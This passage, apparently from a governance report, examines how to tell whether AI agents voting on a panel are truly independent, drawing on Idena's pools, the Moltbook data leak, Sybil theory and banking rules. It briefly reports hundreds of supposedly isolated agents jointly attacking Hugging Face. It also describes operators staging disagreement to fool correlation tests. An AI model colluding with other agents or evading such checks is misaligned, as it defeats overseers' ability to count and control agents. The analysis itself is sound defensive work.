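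One vote per pool could also wrongly treat independent people as a single voter. Two spouses who shared a node to save money would have one vote between them, even if they disagreed. In October 2022, Zen's *IIP-8* proposed adjusting the rule after new rewards had encouraged friends and families to set up small pools.

midenaio proposed the two changes that led to those new rewards. Under midenaio's *IIP-4* (2022), some rewards would depend on an account's stake raised to the power of 0.9, so a larger stake would earn more in total but less per coin. The stake would not affect votes. Members outside the pools could earn more by adding to their stakes, while operators who cashed out everything would fall behind.

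The formula still favours anyone with many accounts. A stake of 10,000 tokens in one account has a weight of 10,000^0.9, or about 3,981. The same tokens spread equally over 100 accounts have a combined weight of about 6,310, nearly 60 per cent more. *IIP-4* acknowledges this advantage and counts it as a benefit, because it would encourage pools to put money into each account.

The second change, *IIP-5*, applied the same formula to the rewards for running a node. In midenaio's model, the share paid directly to the 38 largest pools fell from 47 to 32 per cent, while the share paid to nodes outside the pools rose from 6 to 22 per cent. The largest pools still received the most. The pools of unknown origin closed after this change, and the Indonesian pool closed after later ones. Idena itself survived, but the identity service Human Passport stopped accepting Idena accounts as evidence of personhood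 in January 2026, according to its *Idena Stamp (Retired)*.

### Remedies for collusion

Ohlhaver and colleagues do not want to ban pools, because operators would hide them again and because separating exploitation from honest cooperation would require close surveillance of members. They propose giving more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Support for a payment from 500 accounts that always vote together would count for less than support from a smaller number of accounts from rival groups. Other voting rules also discount related voters.

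They would combine this with peer prediction, which scores each person's answers against other people's when nobody knows the truth. They also suggest replacing a single global identity with many overlapping ones, based on the groups a person belongs to, so that someone who controlled one group would have less power over the rest.

These ideas are only a sketch, and the study does not test them. An operator with members' keys could stage disagreement, just as it could to fool a decision-history test, and then have the accounts vote together on an important payment. The rule would reward this as agreement between rivals. Peer prediction would face a similar problem if one operator supplied many of the answers. The rule could also penalise tenants who vote together because they have the same landlord. And someone would need to know who belongs to which group, which brings back some of the surveillance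 that the researchers want to avoid.

Cryptographers have tried to stop vote-selling by having voters prove that they can use their keys freely. Such a proof would not have exposed Idena's operators, because it shows only that somebody has full access to the key, and in a puppeteered account the operator has that access.

### What carries over to AI systems

Idena's operators had to recruit people, pay them and get them to a ceremony every few weeks. Members could also defect. One operator complained of a stolen balance, and it appears from the records that someone with the key took the stake and the pool's rewards. Copies of a model need computing power but no wages, and an operator can replace any copy that refuses an instruction. Partly for this reason, operators can register AI agents in bulk. Simultaneous tests do not help much, because copies can take them at the same time on different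 machines.

On Idena, a person's key being in someone else's hands was a warning sign. An AI system's operator normally holds its keys, so the warning sign for AI systems is one party holding the keys to several of them. Payments into a common wallet are still a useful lead. Simultaneous transactions are weaker evidence than they were for people, because unrelated AI systems running the same software may react to the same news within a second.

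Idena's pools most closely resemble services that vote on people's behalf, such as the AI representatives for shareholders described earlier. A vendor who can change the representatives' instructions has the same kind of control as a pool operator, and checking the shareholders' identities would not reveal that control. The company would need to know who can edit the representatives, and each shareholder should be able to see and overrule a vote before it counts.

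## Many agents, few operators: Moltbook and the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, became popular in January 2026. It reported 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. Idena had about three accounts for each decision-maker in May 2022. Idena's operators had to find a person for every account, while an operator on Moltbook needed only a short program to create accounts.

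### How researchers counted the owners

The figure comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz found that a configuration error let anyone on the internet read and change Moltbook's entire database. One table listed the agents, and another listed their owners, with their email addresses and account names on the social network X. Wiz divided the number of agents by the number of owners. It also helped Moltbook fix the error within hours of reporting it.

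The 17,000 are records in the owners' table, and someone who signed up with three email addresses could appear three times, so the number of people may be smaller. It may also be larger, because the people behind unclaimed agents would be missing from the table. Each agent's record contained a token for claiming ownership, which suggests that an agent could exist before anyone had claimed it, but Wiz does not say how many unclaimed agents there were.

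The average also does not show how the agents were distributed among owners. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and Wiz found that a simple loop could create millions. If one owner had registered a million agents, the others would have had about 29 each, and the average would still have been 88. That owner would have won any vote in which each agent counted once.

### Who directed the posts?

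An owner's record doesn't show who decided what an agent posted. Some owners may have written a few instructions and left their agents alone, and others may have dictated every word. People could also pose as agents and post directly, because Moltbook had no way to check. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted by Fortune (2026), concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The database is good evidence that the fleets existed, but not of how closely people controlled them.

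A control test depends on who *can* direct the agents, so it works without establishing who wrote each post. An owner who ignores 88 agents for a month can still give them all the same instruction before a vote.

People other than the listed owner had that power too, because the database also exposed the access tokens that agents used to prove their identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with a valid token could act on an agent's behalf. Wiz edited an existing post to show that outsiders could do so. The posts and votes from that period would make a poor decision history, since a stranger could have produced or altered any of them.

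### How extra accounts distort reputation and consensus

Moltbook's agents build up a reputation score called karma. An owner with 88 agents could have 87 of them vote for the other one, and a reader might mistake those votes for 87 independent opinions. The database record for KingMolt, one of the most popular agents, showed 502,223 karma but only 18 followers. Wiz does not explain the score, which could reflect genuine votes, a script or someone editing the database.

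Extra accounts can also create a false consensus. Suppose an agent checks a claim by asking five accounts chosen at random and accepting the majority's answer. If one operator holds 300 of 1,000 accounts, it will control a majority of the five about 16 per cent of the time. If it registers another 750 accounts, it will hold 60 per cent of the total and control a majority of the five about 68 per cent of the time. Choosing only accounts with high reputations would not help much if the operator had already used its accounts to raise one another's scores.

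### Why one party can always pass for many

Asking Moltbook's agents to prove that they were distinct would have failed without a trusted authority, for reasons Douceur set out in 2002. His model favors honest participants, since every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. But participants know each other only through messages. Without an authority, they can learn whether two identities belong to different parties only from their own tests or from other participants.

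A test can distinguish two parties from one only if it requires something that one party could not do alone. But the weakest honest participant must also be able to pass it, so a better-equipped attacker can pass it several times, even if all the tests run at once.

Tests that use up storage instead of computing power are a partial exception to the need to test identities simultaneously. A participant could ask each identity to store a large file and repeatedly request random pieces of it, so that the space stays occupied. But honest participants would also have to give up most of their storage.

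Asking other participants to vouch for newcomers makes things worse. Suppose ten participants must vouch for each newcomer. Two attackers who together have the resources of twelve of the weakest participants can get at least ten identities accepted through tests, and those identities can then vouch for as many more as the attackers like.

Even an attacker with the weakest machine can gain many identities if the tests aren't simultaneous. If 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, the attacker can divide them into 100 groups of ten and show each group a different identity. The same machine passes every test, and each of the 100 identities gets its ten vouchers. A network designed to survive when a third of its identities are hostile could then tolerate only one hostile party in 300.

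The argument allows for an authority, and Douceur noticed that some networks rely on one implicitly. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the body that allocates those addresses. Moltbook's owner records included accounts on X, so its information about owners may have been only as reliable as X's checks. A governance scheme can identify owners more reliably because it can use company registers, contracts and courts.

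### Who can enforce common rules

Whether such an authority exists depends on where the agents operate. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The last column of the table shows how these tiers apply to a vote.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis of trust | Number of voters under a control test |
|---|---|---|---|
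| Singular governance | One organisation | Known origin | One, however many agents it runs |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | A shared framework or mediator | One per separate controller, if the rules require members to disclose control |
| Open environment | No central authority | Verification, or no trust | Unknown, unless someone outside can identify the operators |

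Moltbook has features of both the federated and open tiers. Its administrator could have set rules for everyone, as in a federated arrangement. But the platform had no registration limits or identity checks, so its members had little more protection than agents in an open environment.

Reid and colleagues distinguish controls that prevent a failure from controls that limit the damage afterwards. Both depend on foundations such as identity records and logs. In a voting scheme, prevention would mean checking who operates each agent before it registers, and limiting the damage would mean cancelling votes from agents later found to share an operator. Both require a record of who could direct each agent at the time.

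The records should also show which agents created which others. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent generally pass on only part of its permissions to agents it creates. A voting scheme should not let it pass on the right to vote, because an agent with one vote could then add more votes by creating more agents.

### Hundreds of agents from one developer

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another acted together against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

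Reid and colleagues treat each running copy of an agent as a distinct entity with its own context. That is sensible for reading logs or assigning tasks, but it doesn't make the copies separate decision-makers. If each of the 1,200 agents had held a vote, a single developer would have controlled all of those votes.

The July incident showed that isolation can fail, so a developer's promise to keep three of its systems apart is not enough reason for a panel to accept them as independent. Even if isolation held, the developer could still give all three the same instructions. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in the shared design would also appear in every copy.

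About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so agents from one developer do not always act alike. This would not justify counting the two groups as two voters, because the developer could change either group's instructions or switch it off.

### Registration under a named owner

Of the common remedies, only registering every agent under a named owner can directly identify agents that share an operator. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a register that records each agent's model, behaviour and owner. The owner signs the link to the agent with a private key, so they cannot later deny it. If Alice registers ten agents under one identifier, anyone with access to the ownership records can tell that all ten are hers.

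The paper's proof of "Sybil and impersonation resistance" covers only impersonation. An attacker who wants to pass as Alice's agent could try to forge its signature, but the cryptography makes that practically impossible. If the attacker signs with a different key, the register returns the attacker's own agent. But someone who wants a hundred votes can register a hundred agents and sign correctly for each one. The paper acknowledges that mass registration is a separate problem and relies on fees to discourage it.

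Alice could also appear as several owners, because the design allows pseudonymous owners and lets them use existing identifiers such as email addresses. If she registered ten agents under ten email addresses, the register would show ten owners. Since the design assumes no trusted intermediary, Douceur's argument applies to the owners instead of the agents.

Someone therefore has to check the owners. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, which would be slow and expensive for a network with 17,000 owners but manageable for a panel with a dozen seats. The authority must also cancel lost and stolen identities. After a leak like Moltbook's, that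 could mean replacing 1.5 million tokens.

A checked register would provide what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, the link between an agent and a responsible person. It would not reveal when an owner lets someone else run the agent, as many of Idena's members did with their accounts. Knowing the owner also does not guarantee compensation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* states that its design can prove who is liable but cannot make that person pay more than they have locked up in advance.

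### Fees and deposits

Fees and deposits make extra identities more expensive but don't show who holds them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that a fee for each registration makes mass registration "prohibitively expensive", but that depends on what someone could gain from the extra votes.

Suppose 1,000 honest agents each have one vote on how to spend a $2 million fund. With a $10 registration fee, an attacker can register 1,001 new agents for $10,010 and gain a majority. A $1,000 fee would raise the attacker's cost to just over $1 million, which is still less than the fund, and would keep out many honest operators with little money.

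A refundable deposit can be an even weaker deterrent than a small fee. At $1,000 per agent, the attacker would have to lock up $1,001,000. But if the scheme returned the money after a month and it could otherwise have earned 5 per cent a year, the attack would cost only about $4,200 in lost interest. The deposit becomes expensive only if the scheme confiscates it after finding that one party runs all the agents, which requires evidence of common control that the deposit does not provide.

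How long the deposit is held also matters, for the same reason that storage differs from computing power in Douceur's argument. If the money stays locked up for as long as an agent can vote, the owner cannot use it to register another agent. If the scheme returns it soon after registration, an attacker can reuse the same $1,000 to register many agents. A charge that rose with each additional agent would be harder on large fleets, but the scheme would again need to know which agents had the same owner.

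### Ranking by competence

A marketplace could instead give more influence to agents that do good work. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes ranking agents by how often other agents use them and how well they perform, taking into account success, quality, speed, cost and risk. A group of agents can easily inflate its usage by having its members call one another, but poor performance should keep its ranking down.

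Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested this in a simulation with a clique of five to ten agents that mostly called on one another. Its members were mediocre, and slightly slower and riskier than average. After 36 rounds, the clique held the following shares of the total ranking score in three tasks.

| Basis of the ranking | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14% | 16% | 17% |
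| Usage and competence | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Competence only | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Success rate only | 7% | 7% | 6% |

The combined ranking reduced the clique's share by about a quarter compared with ranking by usage alone. Leaving out usage worked better, because the clique had inflated its usage. If there were 100 agents, as in most of the paper's other experiments, the clique made up at most 10 per cent of them and still received a disproportionately large share under the combined ranking.

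The simulation was also a fairly easy test, because the clique inflated its usage but its members' results came from their true abilities. A real operator could have its agents report false successes for one another. Krishanamachari and Rajesh would try to deter this with signed reports and random audits of 1 to 5 per cent of the links between agents.

They also prove a limit on how much usage score a clique can collect. In their formula, a fraction α of the score follows the record of who uses whom, and the rest is a baseline that every agent receives. If *v* is the clique's share of the baseline, then

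clique's share of the usage score ≤ α + (1 − α)*v*

With α at 0.85 and a clique of five among 100 agents with equal baselines, the limit is about 86 per cent, which would give no protection in a majority vote.

The baseline gives newcomers a chance, but it also rewards operators for running more agents. If an operator added 900 idle agents to a marketplace of 100, those agents would receive 90 per cent of the baseline. With the same α for usage and competence, they would hold at least 13.5 per cent of the combined score even if nobody used them. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest a larger baseline for verified agents, which brings back the need to check identities. They would also give more weight to reports from agents with deposits, which favours wealthy operators.

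One part of their design could help find a common operator. The marketplace would look for tight groups of agents that suddenly start calling on one another and select them for an audit. Two companies that had just signed a large contract might produce the same pattern, so it could justify investigating the agents but not counting their votes as one.

A group of excellent agents with one operator would pass every competence test, and for many purposes that would be enough. A customer who needs a translation can hire any of the ten best translators in the marketplace, even if one company runs them all. But the customer should not pay three of them to check each other's work, because the checks would not be independent.

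## Applying all the tests to one panel of six systems

Suppose six AI systems decide how to spend a shared fund, and a motion needs two-thirds of the votes. Developer A runs three of them, A1, A2 and A3, on its own model. Company B runs B1 on its own copy of weights that A published. Company C trained a separate model for C1, but C and A have the same lead investor. Company D runs D1 and has no known link to the others.

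The panel nominally has six voters. A control test counts A's three systems as one, which leaves four. Adding a provenance test merges B1 into that group and leaves three. Adding a funding test, which merges companies with the same lead investor, adds C1 to the group and leaves two.

| Tests applied | Voters | Votes needed | Who can pass a motion | Who can block one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | A with any one other company | A |
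| Control | 4 | 3 | Any three companies | Nobody |
| Control and provenance | 3 | 2 | Any two of A+B, C and D | Nobody |
| Control, provenance and funding | 2 | 2 | A+B+C together with D | A+B+C, or D |

The control test weakens A. A now needs two allies instead of one, and the other three companies can pass a motion that A opposes.

Further merging can restore A's power to block any motion. In the last row, the merged group has one vote. If a majority of its five systems decides how to cast it, A's three systems outvote B1 and C1. A then controls one of the two votes, the same half it had under the nominal count, and B and C lose their say. Giving each company one vote inside the group would let B and C outvote A, but they would still share a single vote with a company they may compete against.

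D's share of the votes rises with every merger, from a sixth to a half, although D is the company the panel knows least about. Someone who wanted to capture the panel would try to look like D, so the panel should test D1 at least as thoroughly as the others.

### How much information the panel provides

On a question of fact, the panel also needs to know how much its members' agreement is worth. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.8 between any two of A's systems, 0.6 between B1 and each of A's systems, and 0.3 for every other pair. For *n* systems with unequal correlations,

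effective votes = *n*² ÷ (sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

The correlation matrix is a table with a row and a column for each system. Every pair appears in it twice, and each system has a correlation of 1 with itself.

| Entries | Number | Correlation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system with itself | 6 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Between A's systems | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Between B1 and A's systems | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
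| All other pairs | 18 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Whole matrix | 36 | | 19.8 |

The six systems are therefore worth 36 ÷ 19.8, or about 1.8 effective votes. The earlier formula gives the same answer if ρ is the average correlation between different systems, which is 0.46 here.

The average does not show which systems are redundant. If A2 and A3 left the panel, the other four would be worth 1.95 votes, more than all six. A2 and A3 lower the total because they give A's errors half the weight in the average. Removing B1 as well would lower the figure to 1.88, and removing C1 after that would lower it to 1.54. On these numbers, one system per company is the best of the four panels in the first table, and merging B1 and C1 with A loses useful information.

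As a check, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses a second estimate that does not assume every pair is equally correlated. This estimate divides the number of systems by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how far the errors follow one common pattern. For this panel the eigenvalue is about 3.45, which gives 1.7 effective votes.

The correlations are invented, but measured ones give a similar result. With the average correlations from *SynthAVE*, 0.53 between systems that share A's weights and 0.34 for all other pairs, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes. The 21 configurations in that study were equivalent to only 2.6, though together they did better than any single judge.

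Both calculations treat the systems as equally reliable. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula compares the precision of raw average errors directly only if all members' errors have the same variance. A system that is wrong on 20 per cent of questions has an error variance of 0.16, more than three times that of a system wrong on 5 per cent. If D1 were that much less reliable than the others, its low correlation with them would make it look more useful than it is.

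### Merging or discounting

If one positive test were enough for the panel to merge two systems, outsiders could use the rule to reduce a system's voting power. Anyone can download A's published weights and apply for a seat with a system built on them, and A would then have to share its vote with the newcomer. An investor could force two rivals to share a vote by buying into both.

A rule requiring two positive tests would count C as independent of A, because their only link is the investor. Whether it did the same for B would depend on what counts as a second test. The errors of B1 and A's systems have a correlation of 0.6, so a decision-history test with a threshold of 0.5 would also be positive. But the shared weights probably cause the shared errors, in which case both positive results reflect the same fact. The rule would also miss a contractor who can rewrite the instructions of three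 otherwise unrelated systems, because only the control test would detect that link. Evidence of control should therefore be enough by itself.

The third option is to keep every system and give related ones less weight. Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin (2022), in *Decentralized Society*, propose this for blockchain organisations. They would record people's memberships and qualifications as tokens that nobody can sell, and reduce the weight of voters who hold many of the same tokens. They reason that support from such voters may be a Sybil attack, and that even honest voters with a common background may share a bias.

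They work out the details for quadratic funding, a way of adding public money to private donations. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so many small donors attract more public money than one large donor. If three people each give $100, the total is (10 + 10 + 10)², or $900, of which $600 is public money. If two of the donors are colleagues who always act together, one rule puts their donations under the same square root:

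(√200 + √100)² − 300 ≈ $283

The colleagues now count as one donor of $200, and the public contribution falls by more than half.

The same rule for votes would still leave A with a veto on the panel. In quadratic voting, a member's votes are the square root of the credits it spends. If every system spends one credit, A's three systems together have √3 (about 1.73) votes, and the other three companies have one each. A holds 37 per cent of the total, so the others cannot reach two-thirds without it.

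People usually have several memberships that overlap only in part, so Weyl and colleagues also propose a more gradual discount. It gives each person a weight, chosen so that

own weight + Σ (another person's weight × correlation score with that person) = 1

where Σ means adding up over everyone else. Their correlation score is the share of one person's memberships that the other also holds. If the panel used its error correlations instead, each of A's systems would have a weight of 0.17, B1 would have 0.35, and C1 and D1 would have 0.57 each. The weights add up to 2.0, which is the highest number of effective votes that any weighting can extract from these six systems if they are equally reliable.

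A's three systems together would hold 26 per cent of the weight, B1 17 per cent, and C1 and D1 28 per cent each. Any three companies could reach two-thirds and no two could, just as under the control count. The discount produces this result without anyone proving who controls which system, but only while the measured correlations are right. If A staged enough disagreement to bring the correlations of its own systems and B1 down to 0.3, all six systems would have equal weight and A would again hold half the votes. Two systems with a correlation of −0.1 would even get a bonus, with a weight of 1.11 each. The panel should therefore merge A's systems first and use the discount only between companies.

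A third rule in *Decentralized Society* infers links between donors from the donations themselves. The more often two people fund the same projects, the less public money each further joint donation attracts, and the total for any pair cannot exceed a fixed amount. This limits the damage from an unidentified group, but the group's total limit grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. If each pair could attract at most $20, ten fake accounts could take up to $900 and a hundred up to $99,000, so the rule offers poor protection against a large fleet of AI systems.

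### What happened when a platform tried discounting

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used a later version of these rules since late 2023. Miller, Weyl and Kanich designed this version to reward agreement between different groups (*Fair Decisions through Plurality*, 2025). For each pair of groups, it ignores donors who belong to both, and a project gets public money for that pair only if it has support from both groups. On the panel, one group might be the systems that use A's weights and another the systems whose companies share A's investor. A's three systems belong to both groups, so for this pair only B1 and C1 would count.

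The first design failed because Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much. It took an extra square root of a donation whenever two groups shared a member or had members who belonged to the same third group. This happened to almost every donation, and good and bad projects received similar amounts. A panel could have the same problem if most of its members rented computing from the same few hosts.

Gitcoin next had to decide how to group donors. It wanted to use certain membership records, but only about 20 per cent of donors had published any. It then tried grouping donors who had supported exactly the same set of projects, but conspirators could easily evade this by each giving a large sum to their own project and small sums to a different selection of others. In the version Gitcoin kept, each project's donors form a group, and a donor's weight in the group depends on how much of their money went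 to that project.

Organisers chose this version, or a blend of it with the old formula, in 32 of the next 38 funding rounds, which gave away about $4 million. All eight organisers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed thought it distributed money better. The sample is small, and one of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin during part of the project. One organiser described a false merge, in which donors who had watched the same projects deliver and independently decided to support them lost influence because they agreed. Competent AI systems would lose influence in the same way when they independently reached the same conclusion.

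### Links that form a chain

If X has the same owner as Y, and Y runs the same model as Z, a rule that merges every linked pair puts all three in one group, even though X and Z may share nothing. On the panel, B1 and C1 end up in the same group only because each has a different link to A. Errors in the tests make this worse, because one false link between two groups of five systems would merge all ten.

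Discounting does not fully avoid the problem. Suppose Y's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with X's and with Z's, while X's and Z's errors are uncorrelated. The gradual discount gives X and Z full weight and Y zero. If both correlations were 0.6, Y's weight would be about −0.7, so its vote in favour would count against the motion. A panel that used this rule would need to set a minimum weight.

Banks have had to deal with such chains because EU law limits their lending to a group of connected clients, meaning clients so closely linked that trouble at one is likely to spread to others. The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Guidelines on connected clients* (2026) gives worked examples. If three firms all depend on a fourth, the bank must treat all four as one group, even though the three have no links with each other. If one firm depends on two unrelated firms, it belongs to two overlapping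 groups, and the lending limit applies to each group separately. If each firm in a chain depends on the next, the bank must treat the whole chain as one group, because a failure at one end could reach the other.

The test in these examples is whether a single event could affect every member of the group. On the panel, pressure from the investor could affect A and C, and a flaw in A's published weights could affect A and B. Neither event would affect both B and C, so the panel should form two overlapping groups, A with B and A with C. If B rented the model from A instead of running its own copy, the investor could press A to alter the model, which would also affect B1. A single group of all three companies would then make sense.

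The direction of influence also matters. The EBA assumes that trouble spreads from a company to the firms it controls, but not automatically from those firms to their owner. Likewise, A's training choices affect B1, but nothing B does to its copy changes A's systems. If the panel has to reduce someone's vote because of the shared weights, it should reduce B's. This would also stop newcomers from taking votes away from A by downloading its model.

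### Votes, safety checks and caps

How serious each kind of mistake is depends on what the panel does. When members vote on behalf of their principals, the panel should merge only A's three systems and let B, C and D vote separately. When members judge a question of fact, nobody is entitled to a particular weight, so it is reasonable to discount B1 for its shared errors.

In a safety check, a false split is usually much worse than a false merge. Suppose A1 proposes payments and a second system must approve them. If every system is wrong on 10 per cent of payments, the correlations given earlier imply that A2 would also be wrong on 82 per cent of A1's mistakes, B1 on 64 per cent, and C1 and D1 each on 37 per cent. A false merge would only rule out a suitable checker, which matters little while another is available. The panel can therefore exclude any system with a positive test, and use C1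 only for payments in which the shared investor has no interest. If that leaves D1 as the only checker, A1's payments would stop whenever D1 was offline, so the panel should recruit a second unrelated checker.

A cap on the votes of linked companies can tolerate more false merges, because a group below the cap loses nothing. Suppose four companies have one vote each and no linked group may hold more than 60 per cent. A and B together have 50 per cent, as do A and C, so both groups comply. Merging them would create a group with 75 per cent, which would needlessly have to give up votes. With a cap of 40 per cent, both groups would be too large, but the panel could bring both down to the limit by cutting A's vote to a third.

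### Burden of proof

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1728* (2024) requires a bank to treat two clients as one if the first holds most of the voting rights in the second, unless the bank can show that trouble would not spread between them. Banks must also assume a single risk when they are unsure how to classify a connection. This caution suits a lending limit, where a mistake means the bank lends somewhat less. In a vote, the same presumption could take away B's or C's vote on weak evidence.

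The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits the size of the position a trader can hold in certain markets, and requires some owners to add their companies' positions to their own. The CFTC lets a person who owns 10 per cent or more of a company count the positions separately only if neither side knows the other's trading decisions, the two use separately developed and independent trading systems, and they enforce written procedures that keep their decisions apart. Two companies that rented the same AI model to trade would struggle to meet the condition on trading systems.

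The burden of proof should depend on who holds the evidence. A knows who can edit its systems' instructions, so A should have to show that those people don't control anyone else's system. B and C cannot easily prove that they have no links to anyone, so the panel should first produce a positive test result and then let them respond. B could use secret test questions to show that B1 makes different mistakes from A's systems, and C could show that it doesn't depend on the investor.

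Under the EU regulation, two companies count as connected through funding if they get most of their money from the same source and could not replace it in time without excessive cost. If C's lead investor supplied 20 per cent of its money, C would not count as connected by this standard, and the panel would have three voters instead of two even with all the tests applied.

### Disclosure and retesting

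Each company should disclose who can change its system's instructions or use its credentials, who owns and funds the company, and which model the system started from. The panel also needs to know about firms that have no seat, because it would not find C's link to A if it asked each company only about its dealings with other members. The EBA gives the example of a bank that lends only to the companies at the two ends of a chain and may never learn what connects them.

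If a company refuses to answer, the panel cannot merge it with another because it does not know which one. Suspending the company's vote until it answers would be fairer than guessing, and would stop D from benefiting from silence.

Demanding disclosure is easier than enforcing it. The CFTC's exemptions require a formal notice, but FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* reports that in 2025 the agency's staff again extended relief from some of the filing and aggregation duties, after three industry associations requested it. A panel with six members could at least check every answer itself. The EBA expects banks to investigate economic links more thoroughly when more money is at stake, and a panel could likewise do a full check before its largest payments.

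The EBA also tells banks to look for new connections at every periodic loan review and before any substantial increase in a loan. An AI system can change much faster than a borrower, so the panel should repeat the relevant tests whenever a member changes its model, operator or main funder. It should also run all the tests at least once a year, and run the control tests without warning.

### Appeals

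A company that loses a vote should see the evidence and have a fixed period to answer it. The EBA accepts that banks may reach different conclusions about the same clients, because assessing economic dependence requires judgement. A panel should expect similar disagreement over C's investor, but a log of who edited A's instructions is harder to dispute.

The other members should not decide B's appeal, because some of them gain from merging B with A. The merger raises D's share of the votes from a quarter to a third, so D has a reason to reject the appeal however good it is. An outside arbitrator with access to the confidential evidence would be a better choice.

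The panel can keep working in the meantime by counting each vote both ways and delaying only the motions on which the appeal would change the result. Suppose C and D support a payment that A and B oppose. If B is merged into A, the payment passes with two votes out of three. If B votes separately, it fails, because two votes out of four are not enough. The panel should hold that payment until the arbitrator decides, but a payment that all four companies support can go ahead at once.
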